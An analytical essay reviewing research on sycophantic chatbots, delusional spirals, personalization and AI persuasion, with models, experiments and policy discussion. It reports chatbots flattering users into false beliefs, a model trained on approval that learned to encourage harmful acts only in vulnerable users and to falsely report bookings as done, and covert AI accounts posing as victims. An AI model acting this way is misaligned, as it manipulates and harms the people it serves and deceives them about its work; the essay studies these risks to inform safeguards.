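Someone who starts out 60 percent confident in the claim is nearly three times as likely to become convinced as someone who starts at 40 percent, and a researcher who saw only the result might think the first person much more gullible. The chatbot here strengthens an existing leaning and rarely creates a belief from nothing, because users who doubt the claim mostly say so and the chatbot agrees with them.

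That conclusion depends on how the chatbot agrees. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a chatbot that replies with examples typical of a world in which the user's stated opinion is true, instead of the most persuasive example. They prove that the average belief across users then does not change, although each user becomes more and more certain. With the numbers above, a user who starts at 10 percent has a 42 percent chance of a reply that suggests danger, which raises her belief to 14.3 percent. Otherwise her belief falls to 6.9 percent. The average, weighted by probability, is still 10 percent.

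If beliefs keep moving until everyone is nearly certain, and the average stays at 10 percent, one user in ten ends up convinced of the false claim. In Chandra and colleagues' version, where the chatbot always agrees, only about two in 10,000 do. These figures are not forecasts, but they show how much the harm from an unlikely claim depends on the chatbot's exact behaviour.

### Two remedies in the model

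As one remedy, Chandra and colleagues tested a chatbot that could not invent anything but could choose which true report to mention. Spirals became less common, but sycophancy still caused them. When the user voices the false claim, at least one of the day's two reports supports it 64 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a report picked at random. The researchers used two reports for convenience. With ten, the chatbot would find a supporting one more than 99 percent of the time. A chatbot that can search the web has far more than ten, so a ban on invention may reduce spirals less in real chatbots than the simulation suggests.

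The other remedy is to warn users. The informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and uses its replies to estimate how often it is, while also revising her belief about vaccines. Spirals became much rarer, but when between 10 and 50 percent of replies were sycophantic, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above that range the risk fell because she noticed such frequent sycophancy. When the researchers combined the remedies, an honest but selective chatbot misled the informed user more often than one that invented claims, probably because its selection was harder to detect. Torres and Allan Brooks of the Human Line Project both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but they continued to spiral.

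### How realistic the model is

Whether a real conversation would spiral depends partly on how often the chatbot is sycophantic. A user who is almost sure of the false claim voices it nearly every time, so sycophantic replies nearly always support it, while impartial replies support it 2 times in 5. If a share π of replies is sycophantic, the share that supports the claim is about 0.4 + 0.6π, which exceeds half only when π is above one in six. Below that, the replies tend to weaken her belief.

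Chandra and colleagues take π to be 50 to 70 percent, based on tests by Fanous and colleagues on medical and mathematical questions. Batista and Griffiths report that, in the same tests, models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 percent of cases, just below the threshold. Models seem to give in more readily on personal matters. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 percent of cases. These tests measure different things, but they suggest that the loop is more dangerous for beliefs about a spouse or a destiny than for beliefs about arithmetic.

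The size of each update is also a guess. In the model, two agreeable replies raise a belief from 50 to 69 percent, while in the experiment with debaters described earlier, a whole conversation with an AI moved opinion by about 14 points. If each reply multiplied the odds by 1.05 instead of 1.5, it would take at least 95 agreeable replies to reach 99 percent. Few casual users would receive that many, but the logs of Moore and colleagues' 19 participants averaged more than 20,000 messages each. If updates are that weak, spirals would depend heavily on how much a person uses the chatbot.

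Other assumptions could make the model understate or overstate the risk. People probably bring their worries to a chatbot more often than the things they feel sure of. A user who starts at 10 percent but mentions only her worry would reach 99 percent after 17 agreeable replies. But the model's user has no friends, doctors or newspapers, and she gives the chatbot's twelfth agreement as much weight as its first. The claim in the model also never changes, whereas real users often move from one belief to a grander one.

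In an experiment with 557 people, Batista and Griffiths tested the central assumption, that people treat selected examples as fresh evidence. Participants had to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The table shows four of the five versions.

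| The chatbot's sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The uninstructed chatbot worked much like the one told to confirm guesses, and people who saw its sequences became more confident even though hardly any had found the rule. This supports the assumption, but the task was a number puzzle that lasted about five minutes and had no stakes, and participants had no reason to hold on to a wrong guess.

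Mehta and colleagues looked for the loop in real conversations, using what appear to be the same 19 chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied. A language model labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not. The researchers tested whether a delusional message from the user or the chatbot made later delusional messages from either more likely. A delusional chatbot message multiplied the odds that the user's next message was delusional by up to about 3.5, and this effect roughly halved with each further user message. A statistical model that included the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the logs much better than one in which chatbots only echoed their users.

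Users had a much stronger immediate effect on the chatbot, but it faded faster. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This suggests that a chatbot keeps a delusion going partly by staying consistent with itself. If so, it would help if chatbots could correct themselves after endorsing something false.

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns don't prove causation. A worsening illness could make a user's messages more delusional for days, and anything that lasts longer than a few messages can look like influence. The language model that labelled the messages also saw the three before each one, so a short reply such as "exactly" may have counted as delusional only because the chatbot's message was. Mehta and colleagues report that the chatbot's influence varied relatively little between the 19 people, but it multiplied the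 odds by about 6.5 for a person one standard deviation above the average and by 1.9 for someone one below. All 19 had spiralled, so the logs can't show how such people differ from those who don't.

### Experiments on sycophancy in ordinary users

Randomized experiments can measure a sycophantic chatbot's effects, though only over minutes or weeks and mostly in healthy people. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments, with 3,285 people in total. According to Hedrih (*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 2026), the first assigned 1,083 Americans to discuss gun control with an agreeable, a disagreeable or an uninstructed version of GPT-4o, or to talk to GPT-4o about pets. The other two extended this to abortion, immigration and healthcare, and to newer models.

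Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the opposite. People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased. In the third experiment, some chatbots supplied facts and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. That fits Chandra and colleagues' finding that a chatbot can mislead people by choosing which true reports to share.

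In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They were 13 percent more likely to say they would use the model again for similar questions. The Decoder reports that neither a neutral tone nor knowing that the reply came from an AI protected people.

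However, the researchers told the comparison version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the difference between the two versions came from agreement and how much from criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week trial that avoids this problem. The trial assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions.

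The sycophantic chatbot did not make people more certain of their views or less intellectually humble than the neutral one did. But it reduced their preference for advice from friends and family over the chatbot by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and their satisfaction with real social contact was 0.19 points lower. Over three weeks, agreement seems to change whom people turn to more than what they believe. However, the chatbot started each session without memory, and participants discussed a range of everyday topics, so nobody built up one belief over many conversations.

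An economics experiment points the other way. According to its abstract, quoted by Human Progress, 1,500 people received AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. The model flattered them and mostly gave reasons supporting their initial leanings, yet on average its advice moved their choices away from those leanings, contrary to what most surveyed experts had predicted. One possible reason is that people had already thought of the arguments on their own side, so the few opposing ones were new to them. A user in a spiral may get hardly any opposing arguments, in which case this result would be a poor guide to spirals.

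None of these experiments has found a minority that drives the effects. Cheng and colleagues found no significant differences in the effects by personality, demographics or attitudes to AI, and infer that anyone can be susceptible. The three-week trial likewise found no difference by social ties, agreeableness or prior trust in AI. But these tests are weak. With about 340 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect a difference in effect between two halves of the sample only if it was at least about 0.43 standard deviations, roughly twice the average effects it found. The tests would also miss a minority whose members had no recorded trait in common.

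### Memory and long conversations

In the model, anything that makes the chatbot agree more often makes a spiral more likely, and memory seems to make it agree more. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested 14 models and found that a one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the question, raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Profiles describing someone else made little difference. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that stored profiles were associated with 16 to 45 percent more agreement in three models, and with no significant change in GPT 5.1. In *PersistBench*, most models endorsed a belief stored in memory in more than 90 percent of test cases, but did so much less often with memory switched off.

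*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared memory systems, which extract and save facts about the user, with models that read the earlier conversation. The memory systems were more sycophantic, largely because of the extraction step. A summary may record that a user believes something but omit the reasons given against it. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found across nine models that the effect of personalization on a model's independence depends on the role the model plays.

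*From Preference Data to Personalization* found that long technical conversations slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, while conversations that revealed a personality increased it, even when the personality was not the user's. Length alone therefore does not seem to be the problem. The effect of a profile also weakened when a long text separated it from the question, but a memory system can cancel that protection by bringing the profile back each time. It can also carry a delusion into a new conversation, where the loop might otherwise have broken. All these tests measure what models write, usually in reply to invented users, so they show that memory strengthens one link in the loop but not that it changes what anyone believes.

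### Users like the riskier conversations

Users may also keep the loop going by choice. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. They also tested a model that Claude's developers might use in training to predict which replies people prefer. It sometimes favoured the riskier reply, even though it was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

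These ratings fit all three explanations, because someone who is already convinced will also enjoy agreement. They do suggest that the people most affected will come back, so more susceptible people would also get more exposure. A developer that trains a chatbot on such ratings may also make it agree more with everyone. The preference is common but far from universal. In the research behind the three-week trial, 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

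### A study that would separate the explanations

Mehta and colleagues note that deliberately producing delusions in an experiment would be unethical. A company could instead, with users' consent, randomly give some of them a version that agrees less and doesn't store their beliefs, while the others keep the version they already use. Researchers would ask both groups about unusual beliefs before the study and again after six months, including how firmly they hold the beliefs, how much time the beliefs take up, and how much distress they cause. Researchers should ask these questions outside the chatbot, because a user who gets less agreement may stop telling it about a belief he still holds.

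If chatbots create false beliefs, people who use the less agreeable version should form fewer new ones, even if they reported none at the start. If chatbots amplify existing beliefs, most of the difference should appear among people who already had a suspicion, and those using the less agreeable version should hold it less firmly after six months. If chatbots only reveal an existing illness, both groups should end up with equally many and equally firm delusions, though fewer might involve the chatbot among users of the less agreeable version. A third group could use a version that argues back, since psychiatrists have found that contradicting a delusion often fails to weaken it.

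If one user in 10,000 spirals within six months and the new version halves that rate, the study would need about 470,000 people in each group. It would need about 47,000 if it enrolled only heavy users and one in 1,000 of them spirals. Medical diagnoses would be a much weaker measure, because detecting a 5 percent change in new cases of psychosis over a year would take about 26 million people in each group. By questioning the same people twice, researchers could also see whether a few users account for most of the difference, if those who spiral answer the second questionnaire.

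## Which pattern matters for which harm from personalized AI

Until someone runs a trial like that, people assessing the risk from personalized AI have to reason from short experiments and case reports. They have followed two lines of argument and reached opposite conclusions.

### Two arguments about the risk

The tailoring argument starts from survey experiments:

1. A message moves different groups by about the same amount.
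2. Tailoring a message to the person therefore adds little to its effect.
3. Whatever personalization adds to an AI's influence appears as a tailoring gain.
4. Personalized AI therefore adds little risk beyond that of persuasive AI in general.

Of the sources here, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) comes closest to making the whole argument. Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies the effects of AI on society, writes that personalizing answers "did not do very much" in the British experiments, and that persuaders have a harder problem in getting anyone's attention. His argument is about persuasion by reasons that people can inspect and reject, which he distinguishes from manipulation, so he does not claim that personalized AI is harmless.

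The third premise is the weakest. The second doesn't follow from the first, but direct tests of tailoring support the second, at least for short conversations with strangers. Those tests measure how much further tailored messages move people towards a position the experimenter chose than untailored ones do. Personalization may also help a system identify persuadable people, keep them talking longer, or agree more closely with what each of them already thinks, but the tests don't measure these effects.

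The vulnerability argument starts from case reports and usage data:

1. Conversations with chatbots severely harm a few users.
2. An AI that knows its users can find people's weaknesses or deepen them.
3. Harm to so few people barely changes an average effect.
4. Average effects therefore understate the risk from personalized AI.

Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) gives a popular version of the vulnerability argument. It imagines a nurse who has told her employer's AI platform about her burnout, poor sleep and the cost of her divorce. When the hospital offers extra shifts at reduced pay, she asks the chatbot whether to take them. The chatbot knows enough to work out which argument would sway her, and nobody else sees the conversation. The article also claims that personalized content is 65 percent more persuasive than other AI messages. The British experiments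 don't support that figure. Conversations there moved opinion by around ten points, so a 65 percent gain would exceed six points, but the measured gain from personalization was 0.43 points. The vulnerability argument doesn't depend on a large average gain, however.

The second premise is the weakest. The first needs only a few genuine cases, which the chat logs and experiments in the previous section make plausible, and the third is arithmetic. For the second, it is much less clear whether the chatbots people actually use find or deepen their weaknesses, and the best evidence comes from simulated users.

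### How harm grows with influence

Both arguments could be right, about different harms. If h(*x*) is the harm that results from moving one person by *x* points, then

total harm = sum over all people of h(effect(*i*))

If the harm to each person, h, is proportional to how far that person moves, total harm depends only on the average effect. If h grows faster than movement, the same average effect does more harm when a few people account for most of it. In the two invented populations at the start, total harm is equal if harm is proportional to movement. If harm grows with the square of movement, total harm is 1 million units in the uniform population (1,000,000 × 1²) and 50 million in the concentrated one (20,000 × 50²).

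Elections are close to the proportional case, because every vote counts the same. If 100 million people vote and an AI campaign moves vote choice by two percentage points on average, the campaign gains 2 million votes. If it instead transformed the politics of 50,000 people and affected nobody else, it would gain at most 50,000 votes, or 0.05 points.

That could still decide a very close election. Joe Biden's combined lead in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin in 2020 was about 43,000 votes, and without those states he would not have had an Electoral College majority. But the 50,000 would have to live in the right states and all move towards the same candidate, which probably isn't true of people who spiral into theories about physics or spying neighbours.

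Severe personal harm is different because an average can hide it. In the opening example of a medicine mistaken for poison, if one person stops taking the medicine and a thousand others are unaffected, the average effect is tiny even though that person is in danger. The table applies the same reasoning to other harms.

| Harm | What it depends on | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| A changed election result | Votes added together | Small effects on many people |
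| Falling vaccination rates | The share who refuse, and whether they live close together | Small effects on many people, or large effects within one community |
| Political polarization | The distance between people's views | Movement away from the middle, even if the average stays put |
| Fraud | How much each victim loses | Large effects on a few people |
| Delusion or self-harm | What happens to one person | Large effects on a few people |

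### How small shifts produce extreme cases

The harms in the last row can also come from a small effect on everyone. Suppose the strength of a belief follows a normal curve, and people act dangerously once they are three standard deviations above the average. About 0.135 percent of people are past that point. If an AI moves everyone up by a tenth of a standard deviation, which Coppock would count as small, the share rises to 0.187 percent, an increase of over a third. Among 100 million people, that is about 52,000 more extreme cases, roughly the number of deeply affected people in the election example.

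The proportional increase is larger for more extreme beliefs, while the number of extra people is smaller.

| Danger point (standard deviations above average) | Share past it before | Share past it after | Increase | Extra people per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 18.4% | 16% | 25,400 |
| 2 | 2.28% | 2.87% | 26% | 5,970 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.187% | 38% | 516 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.0048% | 52% | 16 |

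These figures depend on the shape of the curve, and nobody knows the shape for dangerous beliefs. Under a Laplace distribution, which has more people at the extremes, the share past three standard deviations would rise from 0.72 to 0.83 percent. That is an increase of only 15 percent, but it adds about 1,100 people per million. The calculation also assumes a threshold past which a belief becomes dangerous. If harm instead grows smoothly with belief, moving someone from 2.95 to 3.05 standard deviations adds very little harm. Decisions such as stopping a medicine are more like thresholds.

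A doctor who met the people past the danger point would have trouble recognizing this pattern. About 72 percent of them would have passed that point without the AI, and the rest would all have held strong views already. Each would look like an unusual person whom the chatbot had barely influenced.

In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose separated the question of why one person falls ill from why a population has as much illness as it does. His best-known axiom is that many people at small risk may produce more cases than a few people at high risk. In an example from NextGenU, an online provider of health courses, people with slightly raised blood pressure suffer more heart attacks and similar events in total than the smaller number with hypertension.

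Rose also warned that if everyone in a population is exposed to a cause, researchers who compare the sick with the healthy will find only markers of susceptibility. If everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, lung cancer would look like a genetic disease. Similarly, if nearly all students used a sycophantic chatbot, researchers who compared students who had spiralled with those who hadn't might find differences in loneliness or earlier illness but miss the chatbot's effect. To find it, they would have to compare populations or versions of the chatbot.

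An AI that agrees with each user could increase the number of extreme cases without moving the average. Suppose it pushes everyone a little further in the direction they already lean, so that the spread of beliefs becomes 5 percent wider. The share of people more than three of the original standard deviations above the average rises from 0.135 to 0.214 percent, and the share at the opposite extreme rises by the same amount. Personalization matters here because an AI has to know or guess what each user thinks to agree with them.

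### Training on users' approval

Developers could also unintentionally create a system that harms a minority. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of training a chatbot to earn thumbs-up ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers retrained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process.

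In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage them. In a more realistic test, only some users did. Their descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others came across as independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everyone else. The result also held when the descriptions didn't say that those users were gullible.

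Suppose 2 percent of users are vulnerable and approve only of encouragement, while everyone else approves only of sound advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets approval from 98 percent of users. One that can tell the two groups apart and tailors its replies gets approval from everyone, but it gives harmful encouragement to the vulnerable users. This is a counterexample to the tailoring argument's third premise, because tailoring raises average approval by only two percentage points but severely harms a few users.

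Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem. With 2 percent of users vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse on them than before training. Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety data, even as three-quarters of the training material, improved the benchmark scores but reduced the harmful behavior only slightly. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But when the chatbot booked travel, filtering stopped it from falsely reporting that a booking had succeeded, and it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

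The experiment shows that training on approval can produce this behavior, but not how often it does. Real users rarely come with a description of their character, although a chatbot's memory could provide something similar. The conversations were only one or two turns long, and the model was small even by 2024 standards, though the researchers saw harmful behavior in larger Gemma-2 models too. For ethical and practical reasons they did not train on real people, so the study doesn't show how real users would respond.

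Later evidence from deployed systems supports part of the mechanism. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and later said a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Sharma and colleagues also found that users rated risky Claude conversations more highly. Neither shows a deployed chatbot singling out vulnerable users, which the vulnerability argument requires.

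### Persuasion outside experiments

The tailoring argument leaves open how much risk persuasive AI poses in general. Persuasive AI has large effects in experiments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. Linch (2026), of the research organization Forethought, points out in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the donations were fractions of a pound. Linch thinks AI's overall persuasive ability is still between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional, mainly because its effects in the world look modest.

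In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the laboratory results have not held up outside the laboratory. He writes that study participants volunteer their attention, while a political canvasser has to catch people before they shut the door. His main example is the American midterm elections of November 2026. Spending on AI-generated political advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026). More than 90 percent of it supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Tadepalli argues that if the messages had changed minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

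This is weak evidence about AI persuasion. There was no control group, so Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. An ordinary campaign advertisement moves vote intention by less than a point, too little to detect given a four-point polling error. The advertisements were also videos, often of deliberately absurd scenes such as Democrats hiding in a Trojan horse, so they are evidence about whether AI can make good advertisements cheaply, not whether a chatbot can change someone's mind by answering their objections.

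Campaign chatbots match the experiments more closely. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia, which sent voters 23,000 texts inviting them to chat with an AI. About 400 people, or 1.7 percent, did. If each conversation moved support by four points, about the largest shift among American voters in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, the average shift across everyone who got a text would be 0.07 points.

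The few who do reply may talk to the AI for a long time. A consultant at another firm told CBS News that 10 to 20 percent of people who answer its chatbots stay for at least an hour. If that held in West Virginia, 40 to 80 of the 23,000 would have talked to the campaign's AI for an hour or more. The consultant described one woman who, after 30 to 45 minutes, told a chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism, something she said she had never shared with anyone. Because so few people take part, the campaign's influence is small on average and concentrated among those who do.

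The best evidence is a field experiment by Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

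Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. That seems right for elections. With about 1,050 people in each group, an estimated effect of 0.034 could easily reflect no real effect. But we can learn little about severe harm from the experiment. If one user in 1,000 were highly susceptible, the covert group would contain about one such person. The chatbot also argued against users' existing views, whereas in a spiral it agrees with them.

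Limited attention therefore constrains a campaign much more than a spiral. A campaign has to win attention from people who would rather do something else, while someone in a spiral gives it voluntarily for hours a day and chooses the subject. For example, Tom Millar asked ChatGPT about the speed of light without any prompting from OpenAI.

Failed influence operations have the same problem as campaigns. Tadepalli notes that none of the five covert operations in OpenAI's first report on such uses of its models scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. CNA reports that before the midterms, three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew attention mostly from within their own circles. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted by CNA, cautions that some attempts may not have come to light. Successful covert operations would be the hardest to find, so the known ones may be unusually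 ineffective.

Experiments may also understate what AI can do, because ethics rules stop researchers from using the most effective methods. Linch cites a covert study in which researchers in Zurich ran GPT-4o accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. The accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and changed people's minds more often than 98 percent of human users. OpenAI's test, in which contractors rated arguments, had put the model at about the 78th percentile. The two percentiles measure different things, and the researchers scrapped the study after a public backlash, but anyone without scruples could use the same deception.

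### How much better persuasion could get

Present effects may be a poor guide to future ones. In *Persuasion Tools*, a GPT-3-era essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that persuasion has a lot of room to improve. Some strategies work only on particular people, and only after more refinement than any human has the data or time to do. An AI could learn them from millions of conversations with similar people, whereas past propagandists had to rely on slower, noisier feedback. The AI might discover, for example, that raising an awkward question, expressing sympathy and then changing the subject leads half of a certain group to accept a related claim a week later, compared with a tenth otherwise.

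Pooling data across people would overcome the noise that makes it hard to learn what works on one person. If each attempt were as noisy as in the earlier example of a single user, a company that tried each of two arguments once on 19,000 similar people could detect a difference of 0.43 points, the size of the personalization gain in the British experiments. A service with hundreds of millions of users could run thousands of such comparisons if it could measure whether people had changed their minds.

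So far, however, as in the British experiments, training has mostly made models' arguments stronger for everyone. If that continues, better persuasion would raise average effects and the risk to elections without making tailoring much more effective. Cost estimates support the same conclusion. Simon reports an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful for a campaign, but much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing the messages.

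Kokotajlo doubts that persuasion tools will improve massively. He expects gradual progress, with defenses improving too. But he thinks small gains matter, since a tool that made people 30 percent more likely to agree to a request would be a big deal.

### Testing and safeguards

Developers need randomized experiments with tens of thousands of ordinary people to detect small effects on everyone. They need to repeat these for each new model, ideally as field experiments like Kalla's, in which people can ignore the message. Random samples usually miss rare cases, so developers need to look for severe effects on a few people where those effects would occur. A tester could write 1,000 conversations with simulated users who are lonely, manic or dependent on the chatbot, then repeat each with the same request from a user with none of these traits. If the replies are more encouraging when the user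 seems vulnerable, the model is treating vulnerable users differently, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did.

Williams and colleagues also recommend inspecting conversations like those the model was trained on, since other tests may lack the cues that trigger the behavior. Usually only the developer can do this, although outside researchers can simulate vulnerable users.

Rose's distinction between strategies also applies to safeguards. A population strategy changes the chatbot for everyone, for example by making it less sycophantic. A high-risk strategy finds the people in danger and protects them, perhaps by limiting long sessions or directing them to a doctor. In the normal-curve example with a danger point at three standard deviations, undoing the shift would prevent 516 extreme cases per million users. To match that, a high-risk programme would have to find 28 percent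 of the people past the danger point and bring every person it found back below it. If the chatbot instead harms only a few people, changing it for everyone could still work, but much of the burden would fall on users who were never at risk.

Finding vulnerable users also creates a risk, because a system that can recognize loneliness or mania well enough to protect someone has information that could be used to manipulate them. Rose thought that protecting high-risk people and reducing risk across the whole population were not usually in competition, but that the priority should be to control the causes of the overall rate of illness.

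For elections, the obvious safeguards apply to campaigns instead of users, such as disclosure, limits on deceptive material and checks on accuracy. NHPR reports that only about 30 US states have laws on deepfakes in campaign advertisements, and not all require a disclaimer. In most states, according to CBS News, campaigns need not tell voters that they are texting with an AI. These rules would not help someone like Millar, who knew he was talking to ChatGPT.

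The European Union's AI Act deals with the two kinds of harm separately. Article 5, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system's objective or effect is to materially distort someone's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or another. It therefore concerns severe harm to individuals, and one victim can be enough. Because an effect is sufficient, lack of intent alone would not be a defense for a developer whose chatbot had learned through training to target vulnerable users.

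The listed vulnerabilities are narrower than those in the case reports. They would cover a child, and probably someone with a long-term mental illness or in severe poverty. It is less clear that they would cover someone like Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, or a healthy person who is lonely, newly divorced or attached to a chatbot. Another part of Article 5 protects everyone, but only against subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and it isn't obvious that a habit of agreeing with people counts as such a technique. Under either ban, a regulator would also have to show that the system distorted the person's behavior, which again raises the question of what would have happened without the chatbot.

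Moving an electorate by two points would rarely cause significant harm to any identifiable person, so Article 5 is a poor fit for it. The Act instead classes systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk and permits them under conditions such as risk management and human oversight. Because this classification depends on intent, it would probably not cover a general-purpose chatbot that nudged millions of voters in one direction through an unplanned bias.
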